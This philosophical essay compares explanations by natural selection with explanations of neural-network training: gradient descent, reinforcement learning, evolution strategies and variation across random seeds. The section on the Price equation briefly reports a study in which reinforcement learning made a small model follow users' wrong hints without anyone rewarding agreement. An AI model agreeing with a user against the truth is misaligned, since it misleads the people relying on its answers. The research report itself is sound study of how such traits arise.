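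Innate content would face a further difficulty even if the Positive View were true. Zoey the cat's own earlier states indicated food and so brought about the connection, whereas the states that indicated something in the bacterium's case were its ancestors'. Neander could answer that learning has a similar gap, since the brain state that makes Zoey run today is not the one that occurred when she was a kitten. This is fair, but both states belong to one cat, whose behaviour we want to explain.

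Dretske softened his contrast between innate and learned content in 1990, when he replied to critics of the book. A sharp line would be hard to draw anyway, since a kitten's ability to learn from food is itself inherited. It also seems to me that the important difference is whether a process changes an individual that already exists, and both learning and some kinds of selection do. Connections between nerve cells compete within a single brain, and some philosophers have argued that this competition can give functions to structures too recent for natural selection to have built, such as those we use for reading. Because this competition changes an existing brain, as selection among B cells changes a patient's antibodies, it could explain why someone's brain is wired one way rather than another, even on Sober's view.

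### Whether evolution undermines moral beliefs

Most people believe that they should care for their children and return favours. Natural selection may be partly responsible, since ancestors who believed such things probably left more descendants. According to *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, some philosophers are troubled that these beliefs would have been just as useful to our ancestors if they had been false, because they helped by changing how people behaved. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, attributes the best-known arguments of this kind to Sharon Street and Richard Joyce. They target moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. They argue that if realism is true, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified.

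The argument is meant to show that the beliefs are unjustified, not that they are false. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, distinguishes two ways of losing one's justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust whatever supported the belief. For example, if you learn that someone doctored the evidence for a hypothesis, you lose your reason to believe it, but the hypothesis may still be true. Debunkers usually offer an undercutting defeater.

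The philosopher Kieran Setiya objected that natural selection does not explain any person's moral beliefs. At most, it explains why people with certain moral dispositions are common. Mogensen (2016), in *Do evolutionary debunking arguments rest on a mistake about evolutionary explanations?*, developed the conflict between debunking arguments and the Negative View. Debunkers assume that past selection can explain why you or I hold certain moral beliefs, and the Negative View implies that it can't. If the Negative View is right, debunkers can't undermine your beliefs by citing selection as their cause, because selection did not cause *you* to hold them rather than others.

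Witteveen had defended the Negative View, so he couldn't reject it to answer the objection. Instead, *Evolutionary debunking arguments and the explanatory scope of natural selection* (2021) argues that the objection rests on a mistaken view of how explanations by selection bear on justification.

An example suggests why a debunker may not need to explain anyone's beliefs. Suppose a shop receives hundreds of thermometers, many of them stuck at random readings, and the owner puts in the window only those that read 20 degrees. You look at one in the window. The owner's rule doesn't explain why that thermometer reads 20 rather than 5, any more than the school's admission rule explains why a girl reads at third-grade level. But once you know the rule, the reading tells you nothing about the temperature, since

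$$P(\text{reads 20} \mid \text{in the window, it is } 20^\circ) = P(\text{reads 20} \mid \text{in the window, it is } 5^\circ) = 1$$

So a fact about how a group was selected can take away your reason to trust one of its members without explaining anything about that member.

The same applies when selection gives us a reason for trust. Ancestors who misjudged the distance to a cliff edge often died, so we have some reason to think that people's eyesight is fairly accurate. You can rely on that reason when you trust your own eyes, even if selection doesn't explain why you see accurately rather than inaccurately. Debunkers claim that we have no comparable reason to trust our moral beliefs, because selection didn't favour the true ones. The Negative View allows this claim because it is about the population.

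A realist could still look at how one person's beliefs formed. If you opened the thermometer and found that it worked, you could trust it again despite the owner's rule. Likewise, if someone's moral beliefs came from careful reflection that tends to reach the truth, it might not matter what selection had favoured. Levy and Levy (2016), in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, discuss a related objection from Mogensen (2015). Biologists distinguish a trait's proximate causes, which operate during an organism's life, from its ultimate causes, which lie in its evolutionary history. Mogensen argued that ultimate causes cannot debunk beliefs. Levy and Levy reply that evolution still matters. This disagreement would remain even if the Positive View were true, because selection and your own reflection could both help explain your beliefs.

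Mogensen's thesis has a different debunking argument, which doesn't depend on whether selection favoured true beliefs. Whales have horizontal tails and fish have vertical ones because whales are descended from land mammals that flexed their spines up and down as they ran, not because horizontal tails suit whales' surroundings better. Mogensen thinks we have reason to doubt our moral outlook if it depends on similar accidents of ancestry.

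For the argument to work, it is enough that other creatures, with a different ancestry, could have reasoned as carefully as we do and reached different moral conclusions. We don't have to claim that you would have had different moral beliefs if your remote ancestors had been different, which would raise the problem of whether you could have had other ancestors.

The Negative View alone doesn't refute debunking arguments, but that doesn't mean they succeed. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that their central claim has two readings, one that is plausibly true but doesn't affect whether we have moral knowledge, and another that would affect it but is false. Debunkers also need evidence that selection shaped our moral beliefs at all.

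Someone who holds the Negative View can therefore accept both Neander's theory of functions and the debunking argument, because these need selection to explain only facts about types and populations. But they have to give up the claim that innate content explains why a particular animal behaves one way rather than another.

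## One training run as a change in one network

The kitten Zoey was still the same cat after she learned to run to her dish, so learning can explain what she does even on Sober's view. Gradient descent also changes something that already exists, since a network has parameters before the first step of a training run and each step adjusts them a little.

Most of the arguments about thumbs therefore lead to different conclusions when applied to a trained network. Sober, Neander and the others wrote about organisms, so applying their arguments to training goes beyond what they published. The exception is Neander's argument about cumulative selection, which Arthur has already applied to neural networks.

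### The same network with a different loss

Different training can change how a network behaves, whereas different selection could not have given Sober's organism 4 the other trait. Suppose a company trains a network to give polite replies. If the company had trained it to give rude ones, the same network would almost certainly have been rude. It would still have existed, because it existed before the computer calculated any loss. Explaining the network's politeness by its training therefore meets the simple counterfactual criterion, with or without Witteveen's condition, "given that the network exists".

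Helgeson's test for identity is a shared past, and it gives the same result. The polite network and the imagined rude one have the same history up to the first training step, so we don't have to decide whether a network could have had different parents.

Cummins denied that selection explains an organism's traits because an organism's success can't change the genetic plan it was born with. This reason doesn't apply to training, where the network's errors on a batch of examples determine the gradient, and the gradient changes the parameters. Cummins thought the thermostat was a poor comparison for natural selection, but it is a fairly good one for training. If a group of parameters helps a network predict the next word, that is part of why later training steps strengthen that group.

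Neander's main point also applies to a training run. Earlier steps change the parameters, and so change what later steps will do. Unlike the spread of A2 in the two-gene example, these steps change what happens next to the same individual, the network.

But Neander was explaining how *random* variation can produce something complicated, and the changes in gradient descent are not random in that sense. Arthur argues that the usual form of gradient descent is cumulative selection all the same, because it meets three conditions:

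1. The parameters vary, partly at random, because each step uses a random batch of data.
2. Some states last longer than others. The gradient is large when the network performs badly and small when it performs well, so good states change slowly.
3. Each state resembles the one before, because the steps are small.

Arthur replies to the objection that the gradient biases the variation by saying that the same is true of selective breeding, where the breeder controls which variants the next generation will contain. This seems to me the weakest part of the case. A breeder chooses among animals whose mutations arose regardless of what the breeder wanted, whereas the gradient determines the change itself, and no variants are tried and discarded. The conditions for cumulative selection also seem too easy to meet. A marble in a shaken bowl meets them, since it moves at random, stays longest near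 the bottom and never jumps far, but it would be odd to say that cumulative selection put it there.

The strongest objection to treating a run as the development of one individual is that a network may be just its parameter values. If so, every step replaces one network with another. Training would then produce a line of networks, each the only offspring of the one before, and a different loss would have led to different descendants rather than changing any one network.

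However, people don't usually count networks this way, any more than they count a kitten as a new cat whenever a connection in its brain changes. Copying is a harder problem. An engineer can copy the initial parameters, then train one copy to be polite and the other to be rude. Both finished networks continue the original, but they can't both be identical to it, for the same reason that Pust's Y and Z could not both be X. We can still ask how either copy would have turned out if it had been trained differently after it was made. The polite copy would have been rude if it had received the other copy's training, which is enough for Sober's test.

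### Two weights

A run does not explain everything about the network it produces. A very small network shows this. It has two weights (parameters that multiply a signal), *w*₁ and *w*₂, and it multiplies its input *x* by both, so its output is *w*₁*w*₂*x*. The target is *x* itself. For an input of 1, the loss and the change in each weight at one step are

$$L = (w_1w_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \Delta w_1 = -2\eta\,(w_1w_2-1)\,w_2, \qquad \Delta w_2 = -2\eta\,(w_1w_2-1)\,w_1$$

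where *η* is the step size.

Suppose the weights start at (0.5, 0.4), so their product is 0.2. With a step size of 0.01, the first step takes them to about (0.506, 0.408). After many steps they settle near (1.02, 0.98), where their product is 1. If they start at (−0.5, −0.4) instead, they settle near (−1.02, −0.98). The product is again 1, so the two trained networks give the same output for every input.

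The loss explains why the product is 1 rather than 2. If the target had been 2*x*, the same network, starting from the same point, would have ended with a product of 2. The starting point explains why both weights are positive rather than both negative. The loss doesn't explain this, because it depends only on the product.

In fact, no target of this kind would have made both weights negative from the first starting point. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so if the steps are very small,

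$$w_1^2 - w_2^2 = 0.5^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.09$$

throughout the run. *w*₁² can therefore never fall below 0.09, so *w*₁ can't pass through zero and become negative. With a target of −*x*, the weights would have ended near (1.02, −0.98).

Different starting points can lead to the same final weights. From (0.5, −0.4), with the original target, *w*₂ rises through zero and the weights end near (1.02, 0.98), as they do from (0.5, 0.4). You can't tell from the final weights whether the smaller one started positive or negative, but the larger one has kept its original sign.

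Unlike the explanation by the loss, explaining the signs by the starting point raises the problem of identity again. A network that began at (−0.5, −0.4) shares no earlier stage with this one. If a network's initial parameters partly make it the network it is, then a different start would have produced a different network, just as different parents would have produced a different organism. One could reply that the network already existed as a set of locations in the computer's memory before they were filled with random numbers.

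### Outputs that compete for probability

Training has looked like development so far, but reinforcement learning offers the best case for calling it selection. For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. During reinforcement learning, a computer samples outputs according to these probabilities, scores them, and changes the parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The outputs correspond to variants, and their scores, called rewards, correspond to fitness.

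For one method the comparison is exact. Biologists and game theorists describe selection in a large population by the replicator equation,

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt} = p_a\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

where *p*ₐ is the share of type *a*, *r*ₐ is its payoff and *r̄* is the average payoff. A type grows if it does better than average. In reinforcement learning, natural policy gradient is a method that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how far the parameters move. If every output has its own adjustable number, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an update that, for a single choice of output, comes to

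$$p'_a = \frac{p_a\,e^{\eta r_a}}{\sum_b p_b\,e^{\eta r_b}}$$

This is the formula for the dark and pale organisms, extended to more than two types, with *e* to the power *ηr* as the fitness. For small steps, *e* to the power *ηr* is about 1 + *ηr*, so the change in *p*ₐ is about *η* times the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

Suppose one output has a probability of 10% and a reward of 1, all the others have a reward of 0, and *η* is 1. The new probability is

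$$\frac{0.1 \times e}{0.1 \times e + 0.9} \approx 0.23$$

Further steps raise it to 45% and then 69%.

Ordinary policy gradient is less like natural selection. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that its update contains an extra factor, the output's current probability, so an output that is rare gains very slowly however good it is. If there is only one other output, with no reward, a single step of size 1 gives:

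| Starting probability | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 12% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.02% |

The extra factor also matters when two variants are equally good. In the dark and pale population, two types with equal fitness would keep the same ratio. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that under ordinary policy gradient, the ratio instead shifts towards whichever variant was more common at the start.

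The same paper describes an experiment that comes close to selection inside one network. The researchers first trained a small language model on 1,500 sample answers by two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The A and B questions were identical apart from the label. The trained model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then gave it reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. Afterwards the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

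Sober's distinction fits this case well. Reinforcement learning explains why the model now answers as Alice rather than as Bob, but not why Alice refuses B questions. The sample answers had already determined that, much as the children in the classroom could read before the school admitted them.

Yet the model itself has changed. When the researchers trained the same mixed model on B questions instead, it became Bob. They could run the alternative history, which nobody can do for a giraffe. The mix of outputs is a trait of the one network, as the mix of B cells is a trait of the patient, so selection among outputs can explain why this network has one trait rather than another.

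### The Price equation for a language model

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning, treating pairs of a prompt and an output as the members of a population. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in a pair, such as flattery, and let *ω* be the pair's new probability divided by its old one. The change in the average trait is then the covariance of *ω* and *s*, plus a transmission term. A flattering reply remains flattering however probable it becomes, so for traits of outputs the transmission term is zero and the whole change counts as selection. In the example of the rewarded output that rose from 10% to 23%, let *s* be 1 for that output and 0 for the rest. Its *ω* is about 2.32, so the covariance is (0.1 × 2.32) − (1 × 0.1), or 0.132, which equals the increase in its probability.

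In the main experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice sums with four options. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In a later test, the model followed nearly every wrong hint if at least half of the hints in training had been correct, but showed almost no tendency to do so if only 10% or 25% had been. The Price equation accounted for the changes to within 0.033 on average.

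Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, because nobody rewarded agreement with the user. Whether it was selection *of* agreement or selection *for* it depends on what counts as the variant. A single answer is rewarded for getting the sum right, and its agreement with the hint contributes nothing. But a general habit of following hints produces correct answers when most hints are good, so among habits there was selection for following them.

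The close fit is weaker evidence of selection than it may seem, because here too the equation holds whatever caused the change. If an engineer had edited the parameters by hand, the change would still have appeared in the term labelled "selection". Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future ones.

A stronger objection to the selection reading is that outputs don't have offspring and aren't independent of one another. When dark organisms did well, no pale organism became darker as a result. In a language model, all the outputs depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one answer can change the probability of answers to questions that weren't in the training, as happened with the B questions. Barzdukas and colleagues have to treat the characters as the competing variants to describe the result as selection, and this works because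 they had built the model to contain two distinct characters. In an ordinary model, it may be much less clear what the variants are, or whether they stay the same as their shares change.

I think both descriptions can be true of the same run. One treats the change in probabilities as selection among outputs, and the other describes the change in the network's parameters that produced it. The first is useful to the extent that the outputs themselves stay the same while their probabilities change.

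### Frank's general law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has argued that learning and natural selection have the same mathematical form. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, writes it as

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Here *θ* stands for the parameters of a network or the average traits of a population. The force **f** is the slope of performance, or how much performance would improve with a small change in each parameter. The metric **M** sets how far a given force moves each parameter. The bias **b** covers changes from other sources, such as the momentum some training methods carry over from earlier steps, and ***ξ*** is noise.

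In a population, **M** measures how much the members vary. If they hardly differ in leg length, even a large advantage for long legs will barely change the average, and if they don't differ at all, the average won't change. In gradient descent, **M** is the step size, which an engineer chooses, so a single network can change even though there is no variation to select from.

Frank moves from one case to the other by imagining a population whose members become more and more alike. In the limit, the statistical slope across the population becomes the ordinary gradient at a point. Something else, such as the chosen step size, then has to take the place of variation.

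The mathematical connection is real, but it can't show that training is selection. Frank points out that once the terms on the right are known, the update is the same whether or not they came from a population. He describes the law at this stage as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". If we apply the original Price equation to a single network, the selection term is zero, because that network is the whole population before and after the step. The entire change falls under the term that biologists call transmission bias.

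Frank's later paper shows how much such a partition can depend on choice. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, argues that natural selection assigns credit for success to genes much as machine learning assigns it to parameters, and that both rely on splitting a change into parts. For a product *bx*, the rule is

$$\Delta(bx) = b\,\Delta x + x'\,\Delta b$$

where *x*′ is the new value of *x*. In the two-weight network, the product rose from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. Applying the rule with *w*₁ as *b* credits about 0.51 of this to the change in *w*₁ and 0.29 to the change in *w*₂. With *w*₂ as *b*, the figures are about 0.21 and 0.59. Both are correct, and nothing in the run makes one of them the true division. (For a single small step, the two ways of dividing the change nearly agree.) Frank accepts that such a split is only a description until one adds assumptions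 about what would have happened otherwise, which is also what Sober's side has always asked for.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, criticises Frank's law as "taxonomic rather than generative". One can sort the parts of any training method under Frank's headings without learning what kind of evolving population, if any, would behave like that method. Grimmer starts instead from a population that reproduces asexually and divides it into small sub-populations that drift at random. Grimmer finds that gradient descent faithfully simulates evolution if one adds a particular kind of noise. With a fixed step size, the noise has to match the amount of mutation. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent that uses momentum, has to be altered before it can simulate evolution in this way.

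Engineers don't normally add this noise, so an ordinary run is at best an approximation. Even with the noise, the network in Grimmer's simulation seems to correspond to a sub-population, not an organism, because the variation within a sub-population sets the step size. What selection explains about the network would then correspond to a fact about a population, and Sober always allowed that selection can explain such facts. Also, a simulation of a population is not a population, and the network that runs it is still one network that changes.

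### Training with a real population

Evolution strategies are training methods that do use a population. They are decades old, but researchers long assumed that they would not work on networks with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that they do, with a population of only 30. Each round goes as follows:

1. Add a small random number to every parameter, and score the altered network on the task.
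2. Undo the change, and repeat with new random numbers until there are 30 scores.
3. Move the original parameters towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it.

One task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with three billion parameters improved from 10% to 60.5%, while the best standard reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. The small population may not be enough for every purpose, because *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch required large populations.

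Here the variation is random, as Neander wanted, and there are real differences in success. If *ε*ᵢ is the random change in member *i* and *Z*ᵢ is its score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i = \alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)$$

where *N* is the size of the population and *α* sets the size of the step. The second equality holds because the scores average zero. This has the form of the selection term in the Price equation, calculated over an actual population. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) adds that the method aims to raise the average reward of the altered networks, not that of the original.

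But no member of this population survives or has offspring. In Qiu and colleagues' version, the 30 altered networks need not exist at the same time, since a computer can make each one by changing the original in place and then changing it back. Members that score below average also contribute, because training moves the original network away from their changes. In contrast, a short-legged wolf that starves doesn't pass on long legs.

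The strongest objection to reading this as survival of the fitter comes from Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They trained language models on small Sudoku puzzles and on number problems like the one above. For much of each run, all 30 altered networks did *worse* than the original, yet the original kept improving.

This can happen in the earlier one-parameter network, whose loss is the square of the parameter's distance from 3. If the parameter is 2.9, the loss is 0.01. Two altered copies with parameters of 3.9 and 1.9 have losses of 0.81 and 1.21. Both are much worse than the original, but the copy with the higher parameter is better than the other, so the parameter should increase. A small step to 2.95 reduces the loss to 0.0025.

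When Dailey and colleagues made smaller changes, training progressed more slowly. If survival of the fitter fully explained the improvement, smaller changes should have helped, since some of the altered networks then do better than the original. They also tried moving only in the direction of the best of the 30, which worked, but not as well as combining them all.

A defender of the selection reading could answer that the members compete with one another, not with their parent. Weak selection among offspring can improve a population's average even if every one of them is less fit than its parent. This answers the paradox as far as the covariance is concerned, but the next population still consists of new random variations on a single updated network, not descendants of the more successful members.

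Whatever we call the process, the same network exists before and after each round, and a different reward would have changed it differently. The explanation of its behaviour therefore passes Sober's test, as it does for gradient descent.

Much less of where its parameters end up is due to the reward. In a simplified model, Dailey and colleagues split each update into a useful part, along the gradient, and a random part at right angles to it. With *d* parameters and *N* members, the random part is longer by a factor of about

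$$\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

For seven billion parameters and a population of 30, this is about 15,000. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from similar geometry that the basic method is ineffective and unstable for large language models. Qiu's and Dailey's results suggest that this is too pessimistic, and that most of the sideways movement does little harm. If so, the reward explains why the network now solves Sudoku puzzles, but most of the difference between its old and new parameters is due to chance.

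## What the spread of results across many training runs explains

Suppose a laboratory fixes the architecture (how the parameters connect), the data, the loss, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and everything else about a training run except the random seed. Each seed then produces a different trained network, which computes some function from inputs to outputs. The share of seeds that lead to a function *f* is the probability of *f* under that set-up, and these probabilities form a distribution over functions.

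The functions can vary much less than the parameters. In the two-weight network, the final weights depend on the starting point, but their product is almost always 1, so almost every run produces the same function. Nobody can write down the distribution of functions for a large language model, but researchers can sample from it by training again with new seeds. The sample is a population of networks, which again raises Sober's question of whether a fact about a population explains anything about one of its members.

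### Guess and check

Researchers can find a network that fits some data without training it. In a method called "guess and check", they draw every parameter at random, keep the network if it gets all the training examples right, and otherwise discard it and draw again. Like the school's admission rule, this method only filters, so it explains why all the networks that remain fit the data, but not why any one of them does.

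Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked how much the results of ordinary training differ from those of this filter. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent with random batches of data. For each function *f* that makes no errors on a training set *S*, they compared two probabilities. *P*_SGD(*f* | *S*) is the share of successful training runs that end with *f*. *P*_B(*f* | *S*) is the share of *f* among the networks that would pass the check:

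$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g)}$$

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability that a network with random parameters computes *f*. The B stands for "Bayesian", because the formula is Bayes' rule. Suppose one random setting in a million computes *f*, one in a billion computes *g*, and no other function fits the data. Then 99.9% of the networks that fit the data compute *f*.

In the main experiment, networks learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 further images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions. To estimate *P*_SGD, they trained a million networks, stopped each one as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate *P*_B, they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model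 of infinitely wide random networks, which let them sample directly from approximately the right distribution. Drawing networks at random wouldn't have worked, because practically none would get all 10,000 images right.

The two probabilities agreed closely. For the most common functions, they usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although both were many orders of magnitude above the average for a function that fits. The functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's draws. Mingard and colleagues concluded that these networks generalise (do well on new examples) mainly because their architecture makes simple functions common among random parameter settings, not because of anything special about SGD.

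The agreement weakened when 20% of the training images had random labels. Training then gave an average error of 13.4% on the test images, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and the functions found in both samples accounted for only 24.3% of the training runs. A smaller change, increasing the batch size from 32 images to 512 with one common loss and optimiser, raised the average error from 1.1% to 2.7%. Making the step size four times larger brought it back down to 2.1%.

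In Sober's distinction, a filter and a training process are opposite kinds of explanation, but given the close agreement in the main experiment, they would produce almost the same population. Someone who saw only the networks' answers could not tell whether anyone had trained them. We have to know a particular network's history to tell whether the loss explains why it fits the data. A network found by guess and check fitted the data from the start, whereas a trained network began with many errors that training removed.

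Mingard and colleagues suggest a parallel with what biologists call the "arrival of the frequent". Many different genotypes can produce the same structure, such as a particular fold of an RNA molecule. An evolving population tends to first find the structures that the most genotypes produce, so random sampling of genotypes predicts fairly well which structures appear. If so, part of the answer to Neander's creation question is that some traits are more likely to arise than others because more genotypes produce them.

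### Later tests of the comparison

In its strong form, the claim that training samples networks in the same proportions as guess and check is "likely false" for real networks, according to Scherlis and Belrose (2025) in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. One training method with added noise does sample in those proportions, but only after an unrealistically long time. They prefer the weaker claim that training ends up in each broad region of good parameters about as often as the region's size would suggest, but doesn't sample evenly within the region. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) attributes the difference to the noise in SGD, which is stronger in some directions than in others, and to the fact that a run can get stuck where an ideal Bayesian sampler would not.

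Scherlis and Belrose also estimated the chance that parameters drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize Pythia 31M, a small open language model, would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained model. The chance is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, so guess and check is only a thought experiment for language models.

Researchers can carry out guess and check on very small problems. A function that answers at random has about a 1 in 4 billion (1 in 2³²) chance of fitting 32 two-way labels, so even 32 examples are a lot. At that scale, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that networks from guess and check generalised worse than networks from SGD. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) then proved, for a simplified kind of network, that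 how well guess and check generalises depends on the network's shape. As the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better on new data than a single random draw, while gradient descent is known to do well. Under somewhat narrower assumptions, guess and check approaches perfect performance on new data as the network gets deeper.

Other work, with larger training sets, had found that typical networks that fit the data generalise about as well as trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many of the settings that fit the training images reach each level of accuracy on new ones. For handwritten digits and their basic network, the results were:

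| Training images | Typical setting that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 points to about 14. It also shrank in most of Pakman and colleagues' other comparisons, though it seldom disappeared. This seems the best available reconciliation, but the networks had only about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, and the team doesn't present them as models of modern large-scale training.

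Networks with equal accuracy can also differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that learned a type of arithmetic through a sampling method from physics with networks that learned it through AdamW, a common optimiser. Both kinds generalised well. After both had memorised some new, noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original problems right, and the AdamW networks only about 75%. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue more generally that the choice of optimiser affects what kind of solution a run finds as well as how quickly it finds one.

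### The same set-up with different seeds

How much the results of a training set-up vary with the random seed depends on what one measures. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the classic demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same copy of BERT, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added output layer varied.

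All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and pairs of them gave the same answer to an average of 93.1% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences in which the subject and object swap places. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does. Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Apparently the training data fit more than one rule, and small chance differences between runs determined which one each network learned.

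*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a clearer case, in which networks were trained on strings of brackets. Some networks learned to check that the brackets nest properly, and others learned to check only that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Both rules accept "(())", but only the second accepts "))((", so strings like "))((" are needed to tell which rule a network has learned.

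Larger studies of language models have found more stability. The 50 runs in *PolyPythias* mostly improved at the same stages and reached similar accuracy. But two models of the same size that differed only in their seeds agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in the loss and a drop in accuracy. Statistics of their parameters had departed from the usual pattern long before their accuracy fell.

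*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predictions of models trained with different random seeds differed over the course of training. The predictions quickly became alike, then quickly diverged. They slowly converged again in larger models, but not in smaller ones. Similar behaviour can also have different causes inside the network. According to *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), the smallest Pythia models learned to use context to interpret ambiguous words in much the same way whatever the seed, but the parts of the network that mattered most for this were in different layers depending on the seed.

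Averages can hide this spread. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced some of its last layers with random numbers, and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions in the mixture, most of the networks scored close to zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the right format. With 10%, they split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing rate or better. At 10%, the average lies between the two groups, so hardly any network scored near it.

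Larger models seem to depend less on luck for such abilities. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence. Some smaller models never learned to, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, though at different points in training.

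The problem persists in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with three billion parameters. But the measured effect of a new training method on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so researchers using a single seed could have concluded either that the method helps or that it harms.

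Testing one network thousands of times doesn't show how a network trained from another seed would behave. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) therefore counts each run as one data point when it compares training methods. With five runs for each of two methods, there are 252 ways to divide the ten results into two groups of five. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, a two-sided test can't give a *p*-value below 2/252, or about 0.008.

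### What the odds explain about one network

Suppose a network has some property, and 95% of training runs under its set-up produce that property. Philosophers disagree about whether the 95% figure explains why the network has it. Carl Hempel, whose work in the 1960s shaped the debate, thought that statistics can explain a single event if they show that it was highly probable. On this view the 95% figure is a good explanation, but a figure of 5% would not explain why the few networks with the property have it.

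Richard Jeffrey and Peter Railton disagreed. A uranium nucleus may decay in a given minute even though the chance was very small. Railton thought we can explain the decay by describing the physical process, deriving the chance from it, and adding that the decay happened. On this account, we can explain an unlikely outcome as well as a likely one, because the same process produces both.

David Lewis held that to explain an event is to say something about what caused it. He added that if exactly the same history could have led to either of two outcomes, nothing explains why one happened *rather than* the other. We can still describe the causes of the one that happened.

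If all 80 networks learn the answer format from a rich enough mixture, training on that mixture seems a good explanation of why any one of them uses the format, and the details of its seed seem a distraction. The mixture explains something about each network because it changed each network. Hempel's view, which is attractive when nearly every seed gives the same result, is that the mixture explains the format by making it highly probable. But high probability can't be what makes the explanation good. Every network that passes guess and check fits the data, so the probability there is 100%, yet the check doesn't explain why any one of them fits.

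Railton's view fits training runs less well. On the usual interpretation of physics, nothing more can be discovered about why the nucleus decayed when it did. But the 5% for a training run comes from picking the seed at random. Once the seed is fixed, the run can end in only one way if the hardware adds no randomness. From the odds we can judge how surprising the result is, but they leave out causes that we could discover.

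Lewis would ask for those causes. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the network that scored 66.2% and the one that scored 0% differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of one layer, so these must explain the difference. It isn't very informative to say that one network had a luckier seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) finds no seed that does better across tasks, including 42, which has a reputation for doing so.

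Baherwani and colleagues got further by looking inside individual runs. A language model's attention heads determine which earlier words it uses when predicting the next one. The researchers took a model's last saved version without an ability and its first saved version with it, then copied the attention patterns of a few heads, at most 16, from the later version into the earlier one. This recovered most of the ability. Because the two versions are stages of one network, the experiment comes close to showing what caused that particular network to gain the ability.

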